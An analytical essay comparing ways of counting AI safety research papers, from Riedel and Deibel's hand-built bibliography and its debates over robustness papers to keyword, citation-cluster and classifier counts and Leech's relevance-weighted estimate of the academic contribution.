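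The bibliography included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from TAI and contributed something of substance to that challenge. The paper didn't have to mention TAI, because Riedel and Deibel knew that some authors avoided the subject for the sake of appearances and didn't want to penalise them. Far too many papers were relevant to safety to include them all, so Riedel and Deibel excluded any that would probably have been written without concern about TAI. They gave adversarial examples as a topic where most of the work had other motives.

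They also required a paper to have real content about safety, beyond making AI more capable, and to address researchers, which ruled out popular articles but not a scholarly book such as *Superintelligence*. They deliberately set a low standard of quality, and anything a preprint server had accepted would pass. Blog posts had to be well known in the community, because nobody could list them all.

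Riedel and Deibel put each accepted paper into one of two groups. "Meta safety" covers forecasting, governance and strategy. "Technical safety" covers the design and understanding of transformative AI (TAI) systems, with examples including robustness, verification and agent foundations. A verification paper could therefore qualify, but only if it was motivated by TAI safety. Interpretability, fairness and safe exploration aren't among the examples, and Riedel and Deibel describe interpretability of deep learning as on the borderline of TAI safety.

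In practice, the rule favours theory. It generally excludes articles about the safety of self-driving cars and includes articles about the foundations of decision theory for AGI. Riedel and Deibel leaned towards including more speculative papers, where it is harder to tell whether the subject is safety. This was sensible, because few people would study decision theory for AGI without some interest in AGI. But as a result, an agent foundations paper usually passed because of its topic, while someone had to guess the motive behind a robustness paper.

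The choice matters even more for citation counts, because borderline papers on subjects such as self-driving cars have a wider audience and can dominate a ranking. Riedel and Deibel suggested that readers start at the top of their lists of most-cited papers and skip any they consider insufficiently devoted to TAI safety. Two readers who did this could end up with very different lists.

### The counts for 2019 and 2020

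The number of technical papers in the database appeared to fall between 2019 and 2020, but the size of the fall, and whether there was one, depends on what one counts.

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional papers from all sources | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Total with web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

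The last row is easy to misread as a count of blog posts alone. Riedel and Deibel introduce the two figures as what the numbers would be if they included web content, so the figures are best read as totals that contain traditional papers too. Subtracting the row above leaves 33 web items in 2019 and 79 in 2020. If they meant to add web content only to the papers from safety organisations, the figures are 52 and 111. Either way, web items more than doubled. (In a later reply to a reader, 161 also appears as the number of posts in the database from three forums, which is a separate count covering all years.)

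The increase may be a poor measure of how much research people did. Riedel and Deibel call their selection of blog posts "very haphazard" and point out that a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a typical paper. Their coverage of traditional papers from outside the safety organisations was also incomplete. By subtraction, their count of such papers rose from 19 to 32, but that may partly reflect which reviews they searched.

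Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall among safety organisations. It came mainly from conference papers and affected many of the organisations, including the four that contributed most to technical safety. Conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year, which suggests the pandemic wasn't the cause. Recent papers were also more likely to be missed, because organisations hadn't yet heard about all their researchers' work and older reviews couldn't list it, but that should have reduced the count for meta safety too, and it didn't. Without a convincing explanation, they warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

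The four largest contributors to technical safety were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This suggests that machine learning made up a large part of the traditional papers, since DeepMind and OpenAI were machine-learning laboratories and CHAI worked mostly in that area. FHI's output was more mixed. MIRI, the main organization working on agent foundations, was not among the four.

Part of the reason is that MIRI had mostly stopped publishing. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI work in the database for 2020 was papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. By Larks's figures, MIRI's spending rose from about $1.75 million in 2016 to $6 million in 2019. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of that money paid for theory or how much research it produced,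 but a count of papers would miss nearly all of that research. Counts for 2019 and 2020 therefore probably understate the size of agent foundations.

Dates cause a smaller problem. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, then changed the date if a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but counts towards 2020. The total for a past year can therefore fall as its preprints are published, and people who download the database at different times may get different totals for the same year.

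### The argument over robustness papers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley and a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, said the database leaned heavily towards large organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI. He suggested adding papers by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen. Wong and Cohen were lead authors of two of the best-known papers on certificates for image classifiers. Hendrycks, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, had built tests of how well classifiers perform under ordinary disturbances such as blur and fog.

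Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations of any size, and that small ones did better, if anything, because they answered their email. People outside these organisations were hard to find for the database, and Riedel agreed that this was unfair to them.

Riedel added the suggested papers but expected to drop them at the next review as too near-term in motivation. Riedel thought Hendrycks's papers would exist even if nobody did research out of concern about TAI. Paper counts can depend on the version of the database, because the copy Riedel and Deibel froze on the day of release shouldn't contain papers Riedel added in response to Steinhardt, but a later copy of the live library may.

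Steinhardt replied that the database was inconsistent. It had a fairly comprehensive list of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness but ignored most such work from elsewhere. He argued that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were dropped, about half of DeepMind's should be too, since they covered almost identical topics and some of them built on Wong's paper. He thought most of the listed papers from CHAI and DeepMind would also fail the test of whether anyone would have written them anyway. He liked those papers, but he couldn't see what separated them from the ones Riedel planned to drop. He attributed the inconsistency to reviewers relying on an organisation's reputation when they can't observe motives.

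Riedel accepted most of this and was willing to drop most of the similar DeepMind papers too. Steinhardt said this made him less worried that the rule was biased against younger researchers. Neither discussed the effect on the published counts. DeepMind was one of the four largest contributors of technical papers, so if many of its robustness papers didn't meet the rule, the totals of 73 and 50 were probably too high by the database's own standard.

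They disagreed about what would have happened without concern over TAI. Steinhardt accepted that someone would probably have written papers like Hendrycks's within three years, but he thought it unreasonable to demand more originality than that. The published test has no time limit. Hardly any paper would pass if the limit were ten years, because other researchers might rediscover most useful results in machine learning in that time, but many would pass if it were six months.

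Riedel then explained that "motivated" referred to what made a topic stand out from other possible topics, and in particular whether it was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety. It didn't refer to the author's altruism. Riedel also set out requirements for any practical rule. It couldn't depend on a paper's quality, which Riedel and Deibel weren't able to judge, and it couldn't admit everything relevant, because they would never finish. It should include papers explicitly about TAI safety, but it shouldn't exclude others just because they didn't mention it.

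This explanation describes a different test from the published one. A team trying to verify aircraft software might invent a method that is unusually likely to help with TAI. Its paper would pass a test of whether the topic is likely to help with TAI, but fail a test that excludes papers the team would have written without any concern about TAI. A paper could also fail the first test and pass the second, if someone wrote it out of worry about TAI but the idea had little chance of helping. People who say that a rule "based on motive" excludes robustness research need to specify which test they mean.

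Steinhardt illustrated his dissatisfaction with the rule using verification, which MIRI had discussed and Christiano was enthusiastic about. He thought that if a few people at MIRI had worked on it and academics had ignored them, their papers would reliably have entered the database. Instead, verification of neural networks had become a busy academic subject, which he credited to two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang. He considered this strictly better than the hypothetical outcome, yet the rule would exclude the papers that started the field while admitting papers that nobody followed up.

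He saw a few possible ways to resolve this. Perhaps the imagined MIRI papers shouldn't have qualified either. Perhaps there were two kinds of verification research, and only MIRI's kind would have been relevant to TAI. Or perhaps inclusion in the database depended on something other than impact, such as an author's employer.

Riedel chose the first answer and would exclude the MIRI papers as well. Riedel admitted that they might have been included partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to TAI in the text, which makes a connection easier for a non-expert to see but could also make them see one that wasn't there. Whenever someone pointed out such an inconsistency, Riedel would lean strongly towards excluding all the papers concerned, because nothing else was feasible in the time available.

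Steinhardt co-wrote one of the two papers he was defending, which gave him a personal interest in the example but also made him one of the people best placed to know what followed from them. His argument applies to any line of research that begins with a few people worried about TAI and then attracts others who aren't, even if those two papers were less important than he thought.

He proposed including early work that opened up an important line of research relevant to TAI. He would have included the first papers on adversarial examples, by Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues, but not every later paper on robustness or verification. Riedel thought an ideal database would work that way, but he described himself as a layman and couldn't tell from the abstracts of the two verification papers that they were notable. A total citation count wouldn't have been enough, because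 only citations from papers about TAI safety would count, and following citation trails had already proved too slow for a side project.

The proposal would make the database a better guide to what is worth reading. Its drawback for measuring the field is that nobody can recognise the start of an important line of research until others have continued it, so a reviewer in 2018 would have had to guess. It would also change the totals very little, because it would add a handful of founding papers but not the hundreds or thousands that followed.

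### What a rule about motive can measure

The published rule makes sense for donors. Someone deciding whether to fund a safety organisation wants to know what research exists because people were concerned about TAI. If a robotics laboratory and a safety group each publish ten papers on safe exploration, and the laboratory would have written its ten regardless of that concern, the donor learns most from the safety group's ten, because counting all twenty would credit the safety movement with research it didn't cause.

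The rule can't show how much useful research there was, because a method's usefulness doesn't depend on why someone invented it. If "the field" means everything that helped people align AI systems, a count based on motive could miss most of it.

Read strictly, the rule might exclude even papers that almost everyone accepts. If Ngo was right about OpenAI's work on human feedback, some of it would have been published even if nobody had been concerned about TAI, whatever its authors' reasons for doing it.

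The rule also makes a subject seem to shrink as it attracts more researchers. If a researcher worried about TAI started a new line of machine-learning work in 2017 and fifty other laboratories had joined in by 2020, most of those laboratories' papers would fail the test, because they would have their own reasons for doing the work. The founder's next paper might fail too, since one of the fifty would probably have written something similar. Agent foundations attracted far fewer outsiders, so its papers kept passing. Over several years, a strict count would make theory look like a growing part of the field even if the people worried about TAI were all moving into machine learning.

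The way Riedel and Deibel collected papers raised the database's machine-learning share, which worked against the rule's bias towards theory. They had the best coverage of organisations with a stated interest in safety, and two of the largest were machine-learning laboratories that also did a lot of ordinary research. Steinhardt noticed that some of this research got into the database. MIRI's secrecy also kept theory out. Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the rule's bias, so the database can't be treated as a lower or an upper limit on the machine-learning share.

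Riedel and Deibel used the tag "AmbiguousSafety" for papers in their library that they found borderline on a first reading. They asked AI safety researchers to look at batches of these papers and recommend a classification. Anyone with a copy of the library can count the field with and without them.

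## Counts made by keywords, clustering and language models

Riedel and Deibel had trouble classifying 1,500 papers by hand. Software can process millions, but people still have to choose the search criteria, and different teams have chosen very different ones. Their counts for 2019 range from nine papers to roughly four thousand.

### Searching for phrases

The simplest automatic method is to search databases for the phrases that researchers in an area use. Juric, Sandic and Brcic did this for *AI safety* (2020), searching Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020 for work published between 1985 and 2019. They covered ethics, policy and nine technical topics, including adversarial robustness, interpretability, fairness and safe exploration. They could not find a query for verification that returned mostly relevant papers.

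Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. That limits the number of irrelevant papers in the count, but a search can meet this standard and still miss most of the relevant ones. A search of titles and abstracts for "value alignment" would miss the 2017 paper with the simulated backflip, which doesn't use the phrase in either. The researchers acknowledge that their queries may have made the counts too low or too high, and that they didn't read all the papers.

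Interpretability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic. Value alignment and safe exploration also grew, but from a much smaller base. There was little published work on reward hacking or interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system). Juric and colleagues thought this might be partly because some researchers chose not to publish, and mentioned MIRI's policy.

The papers' keywords suggest that the search also collected much research from another tradition. Fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth, appear 929 times, and genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating evolution, appear 738 times. *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the technical papers, more than any other journal. Alignment researchers of the late 2010s rarely wrote about fuzzy systems or published in that journal. The queries probably picked up papers by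 engineers who wanted readable models for their own purposes, and those papers would pass the 90% test because they are about interpretability.

### Following citations from the phrases

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET report, used phrases only as a starting point. CSET had combined several large databases of academic papers and grouped the papers into clusters by which ones cited each other. A paper on fooling image classifiers would end up near others on the topic even if it used unusual vocabulary, because it would cite them.

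Toner and Acharya took their search terms from the DeepMind post by Ortega and Maini, a list of research topics from Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 review of the literature on AGI safety. They grouped the terms under robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which covers methods for learning what a person wants instead of having a programmer specify it. They left out terms too broad to be useful.

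Distributional shift is among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and DeepMind's post lists it with adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration as something robustness research should address. But people use the phrase in many areas of machine learning, so a search for it would have returned a lot of papers unrelated to safety. Toner and Acharya kept "adversarial example" and "safe exploration" as search terms but dropped "distributional shift", which Juric and colleagues had searched for.

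The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the terms and at least half were AI papers. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each and discarded any cluster where less than 40% of the sample was relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

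| Area | Some of the search terms | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial example, safe exploration, fail-safe | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | interpretability, explainability, transparency | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning, human feedback, corrigibility | 3 | 4,039 | 63% or 72% |

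The last column averages the estimates for each area's clusters, weighted by cluster size. Reward learning has two figures because the main text and the appendix give different estimates for two of its clusters. For one cluster of 1,352 papers, the main text gives the relevant share as 81% and the appendix gives it as 56%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

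These totals aren't limited to 2016–2020 but include older work, and they come from a version of the database that CSET replaced in August 2021. The wider date range matters little for robustness research, since its clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014 and grew quickly only from about 2017. Reward learning has a longer history, and its most cited paper is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations.

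Toner and Acharya thought reward learning might be the most awkward fit with AI safety of the three areas, although it sounds the most like alignment. Much of the research in its clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots respond better to individual users. They were especially unsure about imitation learning, in which a robot watches a task and copies it, because a robot can often do this without a richer model of what the person wants. They included it as a borderline case. A count of "reward learning" therefore includes a lot of robotics alongside work like the backflip experiment.

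The count probably missed safe exploration. It was a search term, but none of the eight clusters is mainly about it. Toner and Acharya warn that some reward-learning papers may be in clusters on ordinary reinforcement learning, which wouldn't have been counted, and the same could easily have happened to papers on safe exploration. Verification appears in one robustness cluster, together with software testing. Toner and Acharya didn't search for fairness because it wasn't one of the three areas.

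They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers in which *Concrete Problems* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were among the four most cited works. It contained philosophical writing on AI risk, some technical safety research and a fair amount of futurism. They estimated that 41% of it was relevant, just above their cutoff, but excluded it from the main count because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The main count of more than 15,000 papers therefore leaves out the cluster in which people writing about advanced AI as a danger most clearly cited one another.

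### Training a classifier on a written rule

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later judged papers one at a time. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform "their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. The definition explicitly covers robustness, verification, explainability and bias, as well as distributional shift, which Toner and Acharya had left out of their search.

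ETO includes bias because it assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that a system's makers don't want it to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates therefore counts as failing at its intended function, whatever the bank privately wanted.

The rule is much stricter about theory. ETO excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should consist of, and it considers papers less likely to qualify if they mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work. Read literally, this excludes MIRI's agendas and probably *Concrete Problems*, even though that paper inspired many of the papers the rule includes.

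To apply the definition to a very large collection, CSET staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules for recognising safety papers, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, the share of selected articles that were correct. These rules labelled a much larger set of articles to train a classifier, which ETO ran on all the English-language AI articles in its database. Combining rules can cancel out some of their individual errors, but the classifier still learned mostly from automatic guesses.

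ETO mentions using the year of publication as one of the clues in these rules. Recent papers are more likely to be about AI safety, so the year should help in sorting them. But it is a poor clue for measuring growth, since a classifier trained this way may find more safety papers in recent years partly because they are recent. ETO doesn't say how much difference the clue made.

ETO's first report on the results, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and found that output grew by 315% over the period. An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. The update calls the definition "very broad" and says that the classifier sometimes accepts papers it shouldn't. ETO's *Documentation* adds that the data exclude articles without an English title or abstract, and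 research that companies and armies don't publish.

In April 2024, the news outlet Semafor reported the 2% figure as a sign that people talked about safety more than they researched it. Someone who used "safety" only for work on TAI would have drawn a different conclusion, because 30,000 papers is about eighty times the number of traditional papers from safety organisations that Riedel and Deibel collected for a similar span of years.

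The institutions behind the papers differ too. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the ten companies with the most AI safety articles include IBM, Amazon and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, which has 93. OpenAI isn't among the ten, partly because it was small for much of the period and published some of its research as blog posts. Still, a reader would learn little from this list about what alignment researchers were doing.

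Two counts with the same total can contain different papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counts 29,858 articles from five years in 18 citation clusters on "trustworthy AI", which is close to the total for AI safety. Privacy protection is one of the main topics in those clusters, while ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. The two fields overlap, but the similar totals don't show how many papers they share.

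Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a similarly wide boundary in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review. They searched the literature, mainly peer-reviewed research, by a set procedure, then read and classified the papers that met their criteria. Many of these papers addressed practical problems with existing systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk excludes researchers who come to the subject for other reasons, gives the public a false picture of the field, and makes people who doubt predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures.

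Those are good reasons for a wide field in 2025, but they concern what would be useful and don't show that the alignment researchers of 2018 had an equally wide subject. The choice of peer-reviewed papers also affects the result. Publishing in a machine-learning journal usually requires an experiment or a proof about an existing kind of system, and much of the theory appeared on internet forums instead, so practical problems will make up a larger share of this literature than they did of the field as a whole.

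### Adding the forum

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) included forum posts in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They gathered text from many sources and analysed the two largest that didn't duplicate each other: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for researchers, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They took nearly everything on the forum except event announcements. They chose papers cautiously to limit false positives, starting with Riedel and Deibel's database and adding items from other reading lists, including Larks's 2021 review and Shah's newsletter. The arXiv part of their corpus therefore largely extends the hand-made lists and reflects much of the compilers' judgement about robustness.

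Kirchner and colleagues used a language model called SPECTER to turn the title and abstract of each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first few paragraphs instead. They then applied k-means, a method that divides the texts into a chosen number of groups so that each text's numbers are close to the average for its group. They chose five groups and named them by looking at who wrote most in each and skimming some of the articles.

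| Cluster | Articles | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and mathematics of agents and reasoning |
| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
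| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI |

The five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources contained, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. The proportions are probably still a fair guide to their corpus. Foundations was the largest cluster, with 31% of the articles.

The cluster names can hide borderline areas. Robustness has no cluster of its own, but the most frequent authors in "tool alignment" include Jacob Steinhardt, with 20 articles, and Dan Hendrycks, with 17, who both worked on the robustness of image classifiers. The most frequent author in "agent alignment" is Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, with 55, so that cluster evidently includes some of the robotics research that Toner and Acharya had doubts about.

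Most of the foundations articles appeared on the Alignment Forum, as did most work on values and governance, while work on agents and tools tended to appear on arXiv. A database of journal and conference papers would therefore miss most of the foundations cluster, which is the largest. Its five most frequent authors account for at most 444 of its 988 articles (45%), or fewer if they wrote some together. Stuart Armstrong alone has 154. Counting every article equally gives each of a prolific blogger's posts the same weight as a paper that took a team of experimenters a year.

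In a shorter account of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues describe foundations work as insular and poorly connected to applied research. They also concede that differences in format between papers and posts biased the numbers SPECTER produced. This weakens the finding a little, because if the software grouped some articles for reading like forum posts, that group would naturally be found on a forum. A commenter also worried that reducing each text to two dimensions would leave little besides style and date. The reply was that the study used two dimensions only for the pictures and all 768 for the clustering. This answers the worry about lost information, but style could affect the 768 numbers as well. The names of each cluster's main authors are better evidence, because the software was not given them and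 they still differ between clusters in ways that match known research interests.

The yearly figures had a more serious problem. Output on the two platforms rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, but the number of papers on arXiv seemed to collapse after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method caused the collapse, because many of the reading lists they used dated from 2020 or earlier. The low figure for 2017 is also suspicious, because Larks knew of about 95 papers in 2017 that took up the problems in *Concrete Problems* alone.

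To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 papers that these cited but that weren't on the alignment list. They report an AUC of 0.75, which means that the classifier scores a random alignment paper above a random paper from the other group three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. It also reliably rejected a thousand papers on quantum physics, though that was an easier test.

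They then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they started with. With these papers included, the count rose steeply after 2019 instead of declining.

A classifier of this quality can easily add more wrong papers than right ones, because alignment papers are rare. In an invented example, a section holds 50,000 papers, 1,000 of them about alignment. If the classifier accepts 40% of the alignment papers and 5% of the others, it returns 400 correct papers and 2,450 incorrect ones. In practice, most papers in the section are probably easier to reject than the ones in the test. Kirchner and colleagues skimmed some of the results before choosing the cutoff, but they don't report what share of the 4,621 papers was about alignment. The addition is good evidence that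 their original count for recent years was too low, but much weaker evidence of what the correct count was.

### Having a language model read the abstracts

By 2026 a language model could apply a written definition to every abstract, without keywords or citations. One project used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). The model put each paper in exactly one of four classes: AI safety, meaning mainly misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

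| Year | Classed as AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15.3 |

The scheme gives each paper only one class, so it leaves most borderline research out of the safety count. A paper on fair lending goes to ethics and fairness, and a heat map for radiologists goes to reliability and explainability. The published summary doesn't give the size of either class in 2019, though the project has released its data files. Small changes in the boundary have large effects on that year's safety count. Moving 1% of the accepted papers (27) into the safety class would raise the count from 9 to 36.

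Robustness was the largest safety area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But the safety class contains only 105 papers for those three earlier years, so even its largest area was far smaller than CSET's robustness clusters, which contain thousands of papers. Cohen and colleagues' paper on randomized smoothing appeared at ICML in 2019, when adversarial examples were already a popular subject. The safety class has only nine papers for that year, so the model must have put most papers of this kind in other classes. Its definition of robustness as a safety area was apparently much narrower than CSET's definition of robustness.

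The model could also classify papers only by what researchers chose to put in their abstracts, and in 2019 some researchers worried about TAI still avoided the subject. By 2026, researchers mentioned misalignment freely. Part of the increase since 2019, from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers, may therefore come from researchers describing similar work differently.

The project leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and acknowledges that much safety research appears in those forms. It found only 27 papers on agent foundations in all eight years. Kirchner and colleagues found most such work outside conferences, so the low count reflects what conferences published much more than how much theory people wrote.

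### Why the counts for 2019 disagree

ETO's reports give six-year totals, from which one can estimate the number of papers in 2019. If output grew at a constant rate, a total of 30,000 for 2017–2022 and growth of 315% imply about 3,900 papers in 2019. The updated figures imply about 4,400, compared with nine in the language model's count.

| Count | What it covers | Papers | Borderline areas |
|---|---|---|---|
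| Language-model classification (2026) | Three conferences | 9 in 2019 | Fairness and explainability have separate classes; a little robustness counts |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum and arXiv | 2,845 up to 2022, plus 4,621 from the classifier | Depends on earlier reading lists |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles or abstracts | About 4,000 in 2019 (estimated) | Robustness, verification, interpretability and bias count |
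| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters from several databases | 15,197 up to 2021 | Robustness and interpretability count, with some verification; fairness doesn't |

Most of the gap between nine and four thousand comes from how much literature each team covered. If safety was 2% of AI research in 2019, as it was over the longer period, ETO searched about 200,000 papers for that year, or 74 times as many as the three conferences accepted. The share counted as safety was also six times as high, at 2% compared with 0.33%. Multiplying 74 by 6 gives 444, the ratio of four thousand to nine.

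This division probably understates the effect of the definition. The three conferences published a lot of research on robustness and interpretability, so ETO's rule might well have accepted more than 2% of their papers. If it had accepted 6%, changing only the definition would have raised the count for those conferences from 9 to 162, a factor of 18.

The gap between the language model's nine papers and the 92 technical ones that Riedel and Deibel listed for 2019 is harder to explain. Their list includes preprints, journals and smaller conferences, which would account for some of the gap. They also knew more about each paper than its abstract, such as whether it came from a safety organisation. Finding out how many of the 92 the model processed and excluded would require matching the two lists.

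From 2019 to 2020, the language model's count nearly tripled, from 9 to 26, while Riedel and Deibel recorded a fall in technical papers. Chance could explain some of the rise, since the numbers are small, and an increase in accepted papers could explain some of the rest. The counts may also differ because of who wrote the papers. The project that used the language model could link 5 of its 9 safety papers from 2019 to a safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 from 2026, so most of the growth came from outside those circles. If that growth had already begun in 2020, Riedel and Deibel could easily have missed it, because their database covered outside researchers least.

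## Estimates that weight research by its relevance

The reviewers and classifiers described so far had to either accept or reject each paper. Someone unsure whether a paper on certificates for image classifiers is alignment research could instead give it partial weight, such as a tenth of a paper. This avoids having to sort all verification or interpretability research into papers that count and papers that don't. However, someone still has to choose the weight, and that choice can determine the result when the neighbouring field is hundreds of times larger than the core.

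### Leech's model

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to weight research by its relevance in his 2020 piece *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He was responding to figures that circulated in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Such figures had helped convince Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but he had come to think they left out useful research by people outside the movement.

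Leech used "EA safety" for work at organisations such as MIRI, FHI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, but he left that share out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. He counted anything that helps people control AGI as AI safety, whatever the researchers intended. Riedel and Deibel's rule about motive would have excluded most of the work he wanted to measure.

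Leech had several figures for the size of EA safety. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, and he knew that 37 of them were full-time. Larks's review of 2019 covered about 110 researchers who had published that year. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists in academia were working on AI.

To find out how much of the academic work was relevant, he divided the question into four percentages:

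- C, the share of AI work that is on capabilities
- S, the share that is on short-term safety
- CS, the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL, the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

The relevant share of academic AI research is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Capabilities work counts only if it improves short-term safety and would also help with AGI. A method that stops noise from breaking a classifier meets the first condition because it makes a product safer as well as better, but it may not meet the second. Short-term safety work has to meet only the second condition. Both terms therefore include SL, the share of work that meets it, so the formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S), and halving SL halves the estimated academic contribution.

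Leech then applied a deliberately harsh discount of 80%, counting five units of relevant academic work as one unit of explicit work on AGI. He also left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and the advantages of universities, such as experienced supervisors and access to government funding. Even so, he concluded that academics were contributing at least as much as EA safety, to within an order of magnitude.

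### How much the discount decides

Leech put his own percentages in a linked spreadsheet, warned that its average results were "not to be trusted", and told readers to substitute their own. If, for illustration, we use invented values of 80% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 20% for SL, the relevant share is 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.05), or 1.8%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,620 people doing relevant work. The table compares them with the 110 researchers in Larks's review, whose work counts in full.

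| Discount on academic work | Academics after the discount | Academic share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,458 | 93% |
| 80% | 324 | 75% |
| 90% | 162 | 60% |
| 95% | 81 | 42% |
| 98% | 32 | 23% |

Raising the discount from 80% to 98% cuts the remaining value from 20% to 2%, which reduces academia's share of the total from three quarters to less than a quarter. Changing SL, the fraction of short-term safety work that helps in the long term, has a similar effect. If SL is only 4%, the academic share is 37% with the original 80% discount.

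The estimate also depends on the size of the core. With the 37 full-time researchers instead of Larks's 110, academia's share is still 47% after a 98% discount.

Someone who thinks that academics achieve little because they aren't trying to align AGI could lower SL or raise the discount, but could easily do both and count the same doubt twice. Leech wrote that he relied on the overlap percentages to capture the effect of actually trying to solve the problem, and that this might not be appropriate. He also acknowledged that a continuous discount would be a mistake if short-term and long-term safety were really separate problems. Academic work would then be almost irrelevant, however many people did it.

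A large academic contribution also wouldn't necessarily be a large machine-learning contribution. Leech's examples of useful academic work include AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and the Gödel machine (2003), an idealised program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Both are much closer to agent foundations than to experiments on neural networks. He also lists adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, so his academic total combines theory with machine learning, and his model has no term to separate them.

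### The replies to Leech

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that academic work should be discounted more heavily, because alignment probably requires focused attention and people trying to do something else probably won't help much with the core problems. He suggested estimating the total contributions directly instead of guessing a discount, and put EA safety's share at something like 70% of the work, weighted by value.

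In the invented example, a 70% share for EA safety implies a discount of about 97%. But if SL is 4% instead of 20%, a discount of 85% gives the same split, so we can't derive a discount from Shlegeris's figure without first settling the overlaps. The figure is also one researcher's judgement, not based on a list of contributions. Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. Riedel and Deibel's database couldn't supply such weights because it didn't rate quality.

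Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine safety-relevant academic contributions from about two decades, then remarked that two EA contributions from 2019 alone seemed more significant. One proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent. The other analysed mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, possibly not the one their developers intended. Leech answered that he hadn't searched systematically, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could come up with nine, there were probably many others. This is a fair defence of his numbers, but it doesn't show whether those others were as important as the two he had ranked above the nine.

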